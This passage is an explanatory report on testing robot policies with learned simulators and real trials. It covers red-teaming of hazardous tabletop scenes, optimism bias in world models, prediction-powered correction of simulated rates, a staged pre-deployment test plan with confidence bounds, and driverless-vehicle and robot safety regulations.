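The safety test used red teaming, a deliberate search for situations in which a system behaves unsafely. The researchers generated pictures of tabletop scenes containing hazards and paired each one with a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, kept a scene only if something in it could be unsafe for the robot to handle, the safe course depended on both the picture and the request, and the situation was ambiguous. For instance, the request might not specify which bottle to pick up, or a person might be within the robot's reach.

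The researchers left out requests such as to pour bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those before the robot moved. They wanted scenes in which only the robot's movements would show whether it was safe.

In one scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was in the way. In the generated video, the gripper went for the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

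The video model therefore predicted unsafe behaviour before anyone set up the hazard. But Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many safety scenes they tested or how often the simulated and real results agreed. The 80 combinations and the correlation of 0.86 come from the tests of task success.

The repeat with props also covered only scenes in which the video had shown something unsafe, so it could reveal false alarms but not missed dangers. Suppose the video model had predicted unsafe behaviour in 10 of 100 scenes and the real robot had behaved unsafely in all 10. The robot could still behave unsafely in any number of the other 90, and the only way to find out would be to run some of them on the robot too.

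This method probably predicts some kinds of harm better than others. To predict that the gripper will touch a hand, the video model mainly has to show where the gripper goes. Whether a glass slips or tips over depends on friction and force, and the researchers acknowledge that their model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The eight-second limit also excludes delayed harm, such as a child finding a knife that the robot has left on a table.

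### Predicting failure from edited photographs

An earlier method does not simulate movement at all. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the prediction depends on how unfamiliar a policy finds the starting scene:

1. An image editor changes about 100 photographs of ordinary starting scenes, for example by adding a person near the table. It produces four versions of each, and a VLM picks the best one or rejects them all.
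2. The policy processes each edited image, and a program measures how far the policy's internal representation is from the nearest ones for ordinary training images.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program counts the image as an anomaly.

The predicted success rate in condition $f$ is

$$R_f \approx 1 - \alpha_f$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images that count as anomalies. The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the right answer in ordinary conditions. Their policies succeeded about 65% of the time there, so about 35% of ordinary images had to count as anomalies. If 80 of 100 edited images exceed the same threshold, the predicted success rate is 20%.

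The researchers checked the predictions on a robot arm that had to grasp objects. They tested each of two policies under twelve changes to the lighting, the table and its surroundings, with at least 20 trials per change. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

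The method predicted some results that would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance. Training on these demonstrations raised success rates in those conditions by a factor of two to seven.

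The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in the picture, such as a heavier object. It also measures only grasping success, which can be a poor guide to danger. Adding a person near the table was one of the changes that reduced grasping success least, but it was the only one of the twelve that created a risk of the arm hitting someone.

### Ranking policies, finding dangers and counting harm

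The evidence is much better for task success than for harm.

| What a simulator might predict | Task success | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is better | Supported for some simulators | Not supported |
| Which conditions are worst | Supported for large, visible changes | A few confirmed examples |
| How often it happens | Unreliable without correction | Not supported |

The best test of the right-hand column comes from Peng and colleagues, who ran three VLAs in a physics simulator and on a physical arm. They compared twelve combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 runs of each in both settings. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success (completing the task without breaking a safety rule) and 0.09 for rule-breaking.

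They conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first claim is doubtful because safe success depends heavily on skill. In the simulated tableware task, no policy broke the rule, so safe success was the same as success. In six comparisons, one policy broke the rule more often than another in simulation, but only two of those rankings held on hardware. The twelve data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they provide no evidence of one.

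One of the VLAs, GR00T N1.6, had the same kind of accident in simulation and on the real arm, knocking an object over before opening a drawer. A simulator may therefore be useful for discovering that a robot can do something dangerous, even if it wrongly predicts how often it will happen.

Google's success at ranking policies does not extend to video models in general. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven others by running five policies in each and comparing their success rates with those in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality. The best video model had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. A second run of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with the first, so chance variation between runs explains little of the shortfall.

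Those video models were also poor at predicting when a small change in a scene would make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted a rise, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. Choosing only pairs with large changes in success made the test hard, but developers need to know where such drops occur.

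This doesn't contradict the results of Majumdar and colleagues, who compared much larger changes and needed only a rough ranking. Both studies measured task success. The only evidence about conditions that make a robot dangerous comes from individual examples, such as the hand and the scissors.

No comparison supports using a simulator alone to estimate how often harm occurs. Even estimates of task success err in different directions, so a developer can't assume the error runs one way and correct for it. Google's video model underestimated success. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two other world models overestimated it, most of all for weaker policies, which made the gap between weak and strong policies look smaller than it was.

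### Blind spots that simulator and policy share

A learned simulator may be wrong in the same places as the policy it tests, because both learned from similar data. Recordings of robots mostly show completed tasks. Suppose the gripper holds a glass firmly in all of them. The policy may sometimes grip too loosely, because no recording showed what happens when it does. The video model's training data doesn't include a slipping glass either, so the model may generate a video in which the glass rises with the gripper. The policy's mistake then counts as a success, however many times the developers repeat the test. Randomized physics simulators have the same weakness when every version leaves out a delay that the real robot has.

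Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this tendency optimism bias and measure it as the share of failing actions for which a world model predicts success. They took recordings of a robot succeeding and altered the actions so that they should fail, for example by releasing the object too early or weakening the grip. Optimism bias was widespread in the 12 model configurations they tested. They suggest that a model trained mostly on successes learns what usually follows a given scene, so its predictions depend too little on the action. A model could also produce realistic video of the wrong outcome.

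Yang and colleagues assumed that their altered actions would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, carried out similar actions to see which ones failed. They started with a world model that scores how likely an action is to succeed. After further training on its official data, the model still scored 80% of 484 failed actions above 0.5. Its average scores for successful and failed actions were almost identical.

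Adding executed failures to the training data reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In tests of a different world model with a physical arm, the share of failures for which the predicted images looked more like success fell from 90% to 33%. Adding failures removed much of the bias, which supports the explanation that the bias came from their absence in the training data.

The repair was incomplete, though. In one of the four runs, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, it almost never gave a failed action a high score, but it also scored 99% of successful actions as failures. A simulator that does this will miss few accidents, but it can't help anyone choose a safer policy.

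Several stages of Google's safety test could have had the same blind spots. The policies and the filter both came from Google's Gemini family of models. If the filter failed to recognise a hazard, it could discard the scene before any policy was tested on it. Google had also removed unsafe content from Veo's original training data, which may have left Veo fewer accidents to learn from. The hand and the scissors show that the system can still find some dangers, but more simulated tests wouldn't reveal which ones it would never find, because those tests would have the same gap.

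### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Real trials can reveal a simulator's errors, and a small number of them can correct a much larger set of simulated results. Suppose a simulator finds safety violations in 2% of several thousand scenes. The developers pick 100 of these scenes at random and run them on the real robot too. In those 100 scenes, violations occur in 6% of real runs and 3% of simulated ones. The simulator was 3 points too low there, so the corrected estimate is

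$$2\% + (6\% - 3\%) = 5\%$$

The corrected estimate is 5%, below the real rate of 6%, because the paired scenes appear to be slightly more dangerous than average. The simulator gives 3% for them and 2% overall, and the correction subtracts that 1-point difference.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms. In its simplest form, the estimate is

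$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - f(X_i)\right]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the simulated result for scene $X$, $Y_i$ is the real result for paired scene $i$, $N$ is the number of simulated scenes without a real trial and $n$ is the number of paired scenes. On average, the simulator's error in the first term cancels the same error in the second. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong, as long as four assumptions hold:

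1. The developers draw scenes independently from the range of conditions in which the robot will work.
2. They choose at random which of those scenes to run on hardware.
3. They convert every real scene into a simulated one in the same way, whether or not it gets a real trial.
4. The score has known limits, such as 0 for a safe run and 1 for a violation.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy for safety. Nobody knows exactly how often a child will reach into a robot's workspace, and scenes that developers invent to be dangerous are not a random sample of kitchens. A rate of unsafe behaviour estimated from such scenes applies to the test and may be far from the rate in homes.

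An accurate simulator does make the estimate more precise, but it has to be right about individual scenes as well as the overall rate. The uncertainty depends on

$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(f) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y, f)$$

so simulation helps only if the covariance, which measures how far real and simulated results vary together from scene to scene, is large enough. The example with 100 paired scenes shows how much this matters. The table gives the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, when there are enough simulated runs to make their own contribution negligible.

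| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real trials alone | 6% | 2.4 points |
| Corrected, all 3 simulated violations in scenes with a real one | 5% | 1.7 points |
| Corrected, none of the 3 in scenes with a real one | 5% | 3.0 points |

In the last row, the simulator has the same overall violation rate as in the row above, but its violations occur in the wrong scenes, so the developers would have done better to ignore it.

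Badithela and colleagues found the same dependence on hardware. They used 60 paired hardware and simulation trials, plus hundreds of extra simulated ones, to estimate how well two policies could grasp and place objects. Compared with hardware testing alone, the method needed over 25% fewer hardware trials for the same precision when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and over 20% fewer when it was 0.59. It gave no reduction when the correlation was about −0.05. The experiment only approximated the method's assumptions, since the paired trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and the extra simulated objects came from a separate collection.

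*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to delicate manipulation tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. Like Badithela and colleagues' work, it estimates how well a policy performs, and the method may save fewer real trials when used to estimate harm. In the tableware task, the simulator recorded no violations, so the corrected estimate would have equalled the violation rate in the real trials. Adding simulation would not have made the estimate worse, but it would not have reduced the number of real trials needed.

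Exact pairs are often unavailable, for instance when the real trials used an older policy. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict the real score from whatever related data the developers have, including data from simulations, earlier policies and other places. They then correct its predictions using real results left out of its training. In tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, about the same reduction as running 60% more real trials.

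The related data can come from anywhere, but the real results used for the correction must come from the target domain. Data from city streets could help train a network that predicts how a car will do on freeways. Correcting the network's predictions would still require real results from freeways, and if the question is about how the car handles lane closures, the sample has to include enough lane closures.

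Rare harm is hard to estimate even when every assumption holds. If a robot injures someone in one scene out of 1,000, 100 real trials have a 90% chance of including no injury. If the simulator also produces none in those 100 scenes, the correction is zero and the final estimate is the simulator's estimate for the remaining scenes.

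## A test procedure to use before deployment

Suppose a company has trained a household robot, a single arm on a wheeled base, to clear dining tables in simulation. In training, the robot carried plates, cups and spoons to the nearest free surface and never encountered a knife or a child. Before selling it to families, the company needs to know whether it will leave knives within a toddler's reach. No ready-made test will answer this, since Li and colleagues found that safety benchmarks for vision-language-action models (VLAs) have not kept pace with what the models can do.

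The company could build its own test in nine steps. Each step can expose some failures and will miss others.

| Step | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every difference between simulator and home | A hazard that training left out | A difference nobody thought of |
| 2. Write a safety requirement that can be measured in both | A simulator too forgiving to record the harm | Harm that the requirement doesn't mention |
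| 3. Show that the robot has the skill | Clumsiness that looks like caution | Skill applied to the wrong thing |
| 4. Test matched harmless and dangerous scenes | A skill used on dangerous objects without restraint | A kind of hazard outside the test |
| 5. Record approaches to harm as well as completed harm | Harm avoided only by luck | Harm that comes hours later |
| 6. Vary one difference at a time, then several | Safety margins that run out when conditions combine | Rare combinations of three or more |
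| 7. Test on hardware with safe stand-ins | Delays and slips that every simulator leaves out | Behaviour that changes with a real knife or child |
| 8. Widen use in stages, with stopping rules | Situations that no tester foresaw | Violations that nobody notices |
| 9. Repeat after any change | Safety weakened by an update | Slow changes that nobody counts as a change |

### Differences and requirements

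The parts of a domain make convenient headings for the list in step 1.

| | Simulator | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Dry plates, level floor | Wet plates, rugs |
| Sensors | Clean images | Glare, a greasy lens |
| Body | New gripper, no delay | Worn gripper, delayed commands |
| Objects | Plates, cups, spoons | Also knives, medicines, lit candles |
| Instructions | "Clear the table" | "Put that over there" |
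| People | None | Toddlers, guests |

The last three rows deserve the most attention because the robot could not have learned to be cautious about them in training. The engineers who built the simulator will probably overlook whatever they left out of it, so someone else should check the list against recordings from real kitchens.

For step 2, "handle knives safely" is too vague to score. A usable requirement might be that the robot always keeps the blade at least 30 cm from people and, when a child is in the room, lets go of a knife only inside a latched drawer. A simulator provides exact positions, but in a test kitchen they have to be measured with cameras. If those measurements can be off by 3 cm, the testers should count any measured distance under 33 cm as a violation. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they should score both settings with the same program.

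The requirement also needs a maximum violation rate, and the company has to specify which clearings count towards it. "Fewer than one violation in 10,000 clearings" is much easier to meet than "fewer than one violation in 10,000 clearings with a knife and a child present". If a knife and a child are present together in one in 100 clearings, the second version is 100 times as strict.

### Skill, caution and near misses

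In step 3, the company might require the robot to move a spoon to a low shelf beside the table in at least 90 of 100 trials. Otherwise the violation rate could be low just because the robot drops things.

The robot also needs the skill to do the safe thing. Testers can check this by telling it to put the knife in the latched drawer. If it can't work the latch, it will fail the safety test no matter how well it recognises danger. It then needs practice with drawers more than examples of danger.

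Step 4 uses matched pairs like those of Chen and colleagues. A knife may also be harder to grip than a spoon, so the testers need four scenes to tell caution from clumsiness: a spoon and a knife, each with and without a child-sized doll beside the shelf. The table gives invented results for two robots, as the number of trials out of 100 in which the object ended up on the shelf.

| | Spoon, no doll | Spoon, doll | Knife, no doll | Knife, doll |
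|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 92 | 90 | 81 | 79 |
| Robot B | 92 | 90 | 81 | 4 |

Robot A puts knives on the shelf 11 points less often than spoons, with or without the doll, so the drop probably comes from its grip. Robot B's rate collapses only when the knife and the doll appear together, as it would if the robot were responding to danger. The effect of the combination is

$$(\text{knife, doll} - \text{knife, no doll}) - (\text{spoon, doll} - \text{spoon, no doll})$$

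which is 0 for robot A and −75 for robot B. With 100 trials per scene, chance alone can shift this figure by about 14 points either way, so the test can detect strong caution but not slight caution.

If the company trained the robot on examples of refusing to put knives near children, the test also needs hazards missing from those examples, such as a box of pills. Otherwise a robot that reacts only to the shape of a knife would pass.

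For step 5, testers record whether the robot picked up the knife, whether it held the knife over the shelf, and whether it let go. Suppose that in 300 dangerous scenes the robot never put the knife on the shelf, but in 24 of them it held the knife over the shelf until the trial timed out. Counting only completed harm would give a rate of zero, even though the robot came close in 8% of scenes and a slightly more capable version might put the knife on the shelf.

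Some trials should start with the knife halfway to the shelf as a tester moves the doll into place, because Liu and colleagues' stove policy failed when it took over partway through the task. Testers should also check where everything is once the robot finishes, because a toddler may find the knife an hour later.

### Differences in combination

Testing one difference between simulation and deployment at a time shows which one causes a failure, but it can miss failures that occur only when several differences combine. Suppose the robot stops 30 cm short of a person's hand in simulation. In a real home, a delayed command reduces that margin by 12 cm, a heavy pan by 11 cm and a wet floor by 10 cm. Each alone leaves at least 18 cm, but together they use up 33 cm, so the pan hits the person's hand.

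Six differences with two settings each make $2^6 = 64$ combinations. A team can run all of them in a simulator, but probably not in a test kitchen. Software testers reduce the number with a covering array, a small set of tests chosen so that every pair of settings occurs in at least one. Six scenes are enough for up to ten differences with two settings each. If a failure needs two conditions, at least one of the six scenes will contain both, although an occasional failure may take many trials of that scene to appear. The failure with the pan needs three conditions, so it could still be missing from all six scenes.

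Testers can run most of the trials in this step in simulation, then repeat a random sample of the same scenes on hardware and use the results to correct the simulated rates.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has the same probability $p$ of a violation in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

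$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the company can claim only that the rate is below 1%. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

or about 30,000 clean trials. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days for one robot working day and night. A single violation raises the number to about 47,400.

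A fairly safe robot can also fail the test. If its true violation rate is 1 in 1,000 trials, it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 300 trials. A company that wants to be confident of passing needs a robot whose true violation rate is much lower than the rate it hopes to claim.

The bound of $3/n$ also assumes that every trial is a fresh draw from the situations the robot will face. Thirty trials in one kitchen share the same table, lighting and shelf, so if the robot is safe in one of them, it will probably be safe in the others for the same reasons. A standard adjustment from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

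$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per kitchen and $\rho$ measures how similar results from the same kitchen are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different kitchens) to 1 (always the same). If the company runs 300 trials in ten kitchens and $\rho$ is 0.2, the trials are equivalent to about 44 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 7% instead of 1%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is 26%. One trial in each of 300 kitchens would count as 300 independent trials.

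The company can't estimate $\rho$ from a record with no violations, because every result is the same. It can estimate $\rho$ from a measurement that varies, such as how close the blade came to the doll, which is another reason to record approaches.

The trials also have to cover every hazard on the list. If the company splits 300 clean trials equally among six hazards, each hazard gets only 50, and the robot could still act unsafely in up to about 6% of encounters with any one of them.

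### From the test kitchen to homes

A physical test needs the real arm, floor and delays, but the company can replace the toddler with a doll, the knife with a blunt one of the same weight, and the hot soup with cool water. However, a robot that recognises that the doll isn't a child may behave differently with a real one. To check for this, testers can switch off the motors, show the robot photographs of a real child in the same kitchen, and record the movements it would have made. If these differ from the movements it plans for the doll, the doll is a poor substitute.

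In step 8, the robot starts work in a few homes under close supervision. One possible plan is based on three clearings a day, so each stage in homes takes 100 days.

| Stage | Clearings | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Test kitchens | 300 | 1% |
| 10 homes without children, supervisor in the room | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 homes without children, remote monitoring | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 homes with toddlers, supervisor in the room | 3,000 | 0.1%, counted afresh |

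The count has to restart in the last row because homes with toddlers are a new domain. Tens of thousands of clearings without a failure around adults are evidence that the robot keeps blades away from people, but they don't show where it puts knives when a toddler is in the room.

All these bounds are best cases, because clearings in the same home resemble one another. In the second row, each home contributes 300 clearings. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.01, the 3,000 clearings provide about as much information as 750 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

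Violations that nobody notices weaken the evidence further. If monitoring catches a share $q$ of violations, the bound becomes $3/(nq)$. If it catches half, 30,000 clearings with no detected violations support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 5,000 clearings involve a violation. The company should count each press of the supervisor's stop button as a violation unless a replay in simulation shows that the robot would have stopped by itself.

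The company should write the stopping rules before the first stage begins, while it has no results to explain away. If one robot leaves a knife within a toddler's reach, the company should stop every robot at once, because they all run the same software. Near misses can have a looser rule. Suppose the company expects at most one per 1,000 clearings, or three in a stage of 3,000, and decides to stop a robot at its eighth. A robot that averages one near miss per 1,000 clearings has about a 1% chance of being stopped by mistake, while one that averages four has a 91% chance of being stopped.

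Step 9 applies to a new model, a new gripper or a new kind of home. After an update, the robot runs a different policy, and the old clean trials count only as far as the company can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Retesting also gives an unsafe robot another chance to pass by luck. A robot with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. If the company tests five such versions in turn and releases the first to pass, it has about a 22% chance of releasing one. The company should therefore report every attempt. Each retest should also include new scenes, because engineers will have tuned the robot to the old ones.

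Some changes come without an update. A toddler who could not open the drawer in March may be able to open it in June.

### Cost and rare events

One objection is that no company can afford this much testing, and that even 30,000 trials may not include the rare event that hurts someone. Cars need even more testing. Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's safety analysis covered about 270 million miles.

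Part of the reply is to concentrate the trials where the danger is. If a knife and a toddler are present together in 1% of clearings, then

$$\text{rate per clearing} = \text{share of clearings with the hazard} \times \text{unsafe rate when it is present}$$

Three hundred trials with a knife and a toddler-sized doll, without a failure, put the last factor below 1%, so the rate per clearing is below 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same bound with ordinary clearings would take a hundred times as many trials, but this result depends on the estimated 1% share. If the true share is 5%, the bound is only 1 in 2,000. The calculation also covers only that hazard and assumes that the robot behaves the same way around a doll as around a child.

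Staged deployment is the other part of the reply. Ordinary use provides the evidence that the laboratory can't afford, and each stage limits how many people are at risk if the robot is less safe than it seems. But the stages have to grow slowly. After $n$ clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$. If the next stage is $g$ times as large, the expected number of violations in it could be as high as

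$$\frac{3}{n} \times gn = 3g$$

Each stage in the robot's plan is ten times the size of the one before, up to the move to homes with toddlers, so the evidence at each point is compatible with about 30 violations in the next stage. Doubling the size each time would reduce that number to about six, but it would take more stages to reach 30,000 clearings.

Breaking thirty plates during testing may be acceptable, but leaving knives within reach of toddlers thirty times is not. Where a failure could cause severe harm, the early stages therefore need a safeguard that works even if the policy fails, such as a supervisor with a stop button or a gripper that can't pick up knives. Li and colleagues point out that a filter can hide harmful text after it is generated but can't undo a physical action.

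Staged deployment also puts people at risk who never agreed to it, including toddlers, who can't consent to a trial. The argument for it is convincing when the possible harm is mild or reversible. When the harm could be severe, staged deployment protects people only while the safeguard works. The company can't use violation-free clearings under a supervisor as evidence that the supervisor is unnecessary unless it also counts the supervisor's interventions.

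### What rules and standards require

Some rules for driverless cars already require evidence when the domain changes, and California's are the most explicit. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company needs an amended permit before it can add a new vehicle model or let its cars use a new type of road, enter a new area or exceed the approved maximum speed by more than 15 mph. The company must submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. For most cars, it must also complete at least 25,000 test miles across the intended operating domain.

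*California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the DMV approved the rules on 28 April 2026. By then, Waymo had been offering freeway rides to the public for more than five months.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of rare situations. A company that records no violations in 25,000 miles can claim only that violations happen less than once every 8,300 miles. If a car meets a confusing lane closure once in a million freeway miles, it has a 97.5% chance of meeting none during the test. Evidence about such closures would have to come from the safety case, which can draw on simulation as well as road tests.

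California's conditions for reopening its freeways to Waymo are more specific about the hazard, since they name construction zones and emergency vehicles. The evidence must also cover other situations in the cars' operating domain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). These conditions require evidence from the target domain, but the DMV has not published a required number of closures or a pass mark. Potter reports that it had given no timeline either.

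If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that Waymo's cars would enter fewer than 1% of closures, it could require them to encounter about 300 different closures without entering any. Ten cars passing the same line of cones should count as roughly one trial. The order also bars driverless tests on California freeways, so Waymo would need to test on tracks, in other states or with specialists behind the wheel.

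The United Nations rules focus on whether simulated evidence can be trusted. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the two parallel texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, with monitoring after deployment. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A late amendment proposed by UNECE would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

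These rules therefore require evidence about the move from simulator to road, but they leave much of the judgement to the manufacturer and the authority assessing it. According to a report on the negotiations in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country has to implement the global regulation through its own rulemaking, so adoption did not make it binding everywhere at once. Guidance on how to interpret both texts was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

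The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. They also include a credibility assessment for simulation, which covers how accurate a toolchain is and whether it suits the intended operating domain. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance has a similar annex. Both texts are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

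In such an assessment, the manufacturer should establish the simulator's credibility for the safety measure itself, because comparing other measures may not reveal a safety gap. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, simulated and real success rates agreed closely, but rates of rule-breaking did not. A driving simulator could likewise reproduce braking distances to within a few centimetres and still be wrong about how often a car enters a closed lane.

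UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a voluntary standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case. The developer has to argue that the product is safe across its whole operating domain, reconsider the argument when the product or domain changes, and monitor whether its assumptions hold in use. These requirements cover a change of domain in principle, but the standard sets no number of trials or acceptable rate of harm. A developer could support the safety case with all nine steps or with much weaker evidence.

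The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and its installation in a particular workplace in another. Each installation needs its own risk assessment, so moving an arm to a new production line requires a new assessment. The standard deals mainly with physical hazards such as crushing and excessive contact force, and it has no test of whether a learned policy can tell a safe place for a knife from a dangerous one.

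The table-clearing robot is outside its scope anyway, because it works in a home. ISO 13482, which Chen and colleagues used for HazardArena, is a closer fit. A company could use its hazard categories to extend the list in step 1, then write matched scenes for each.
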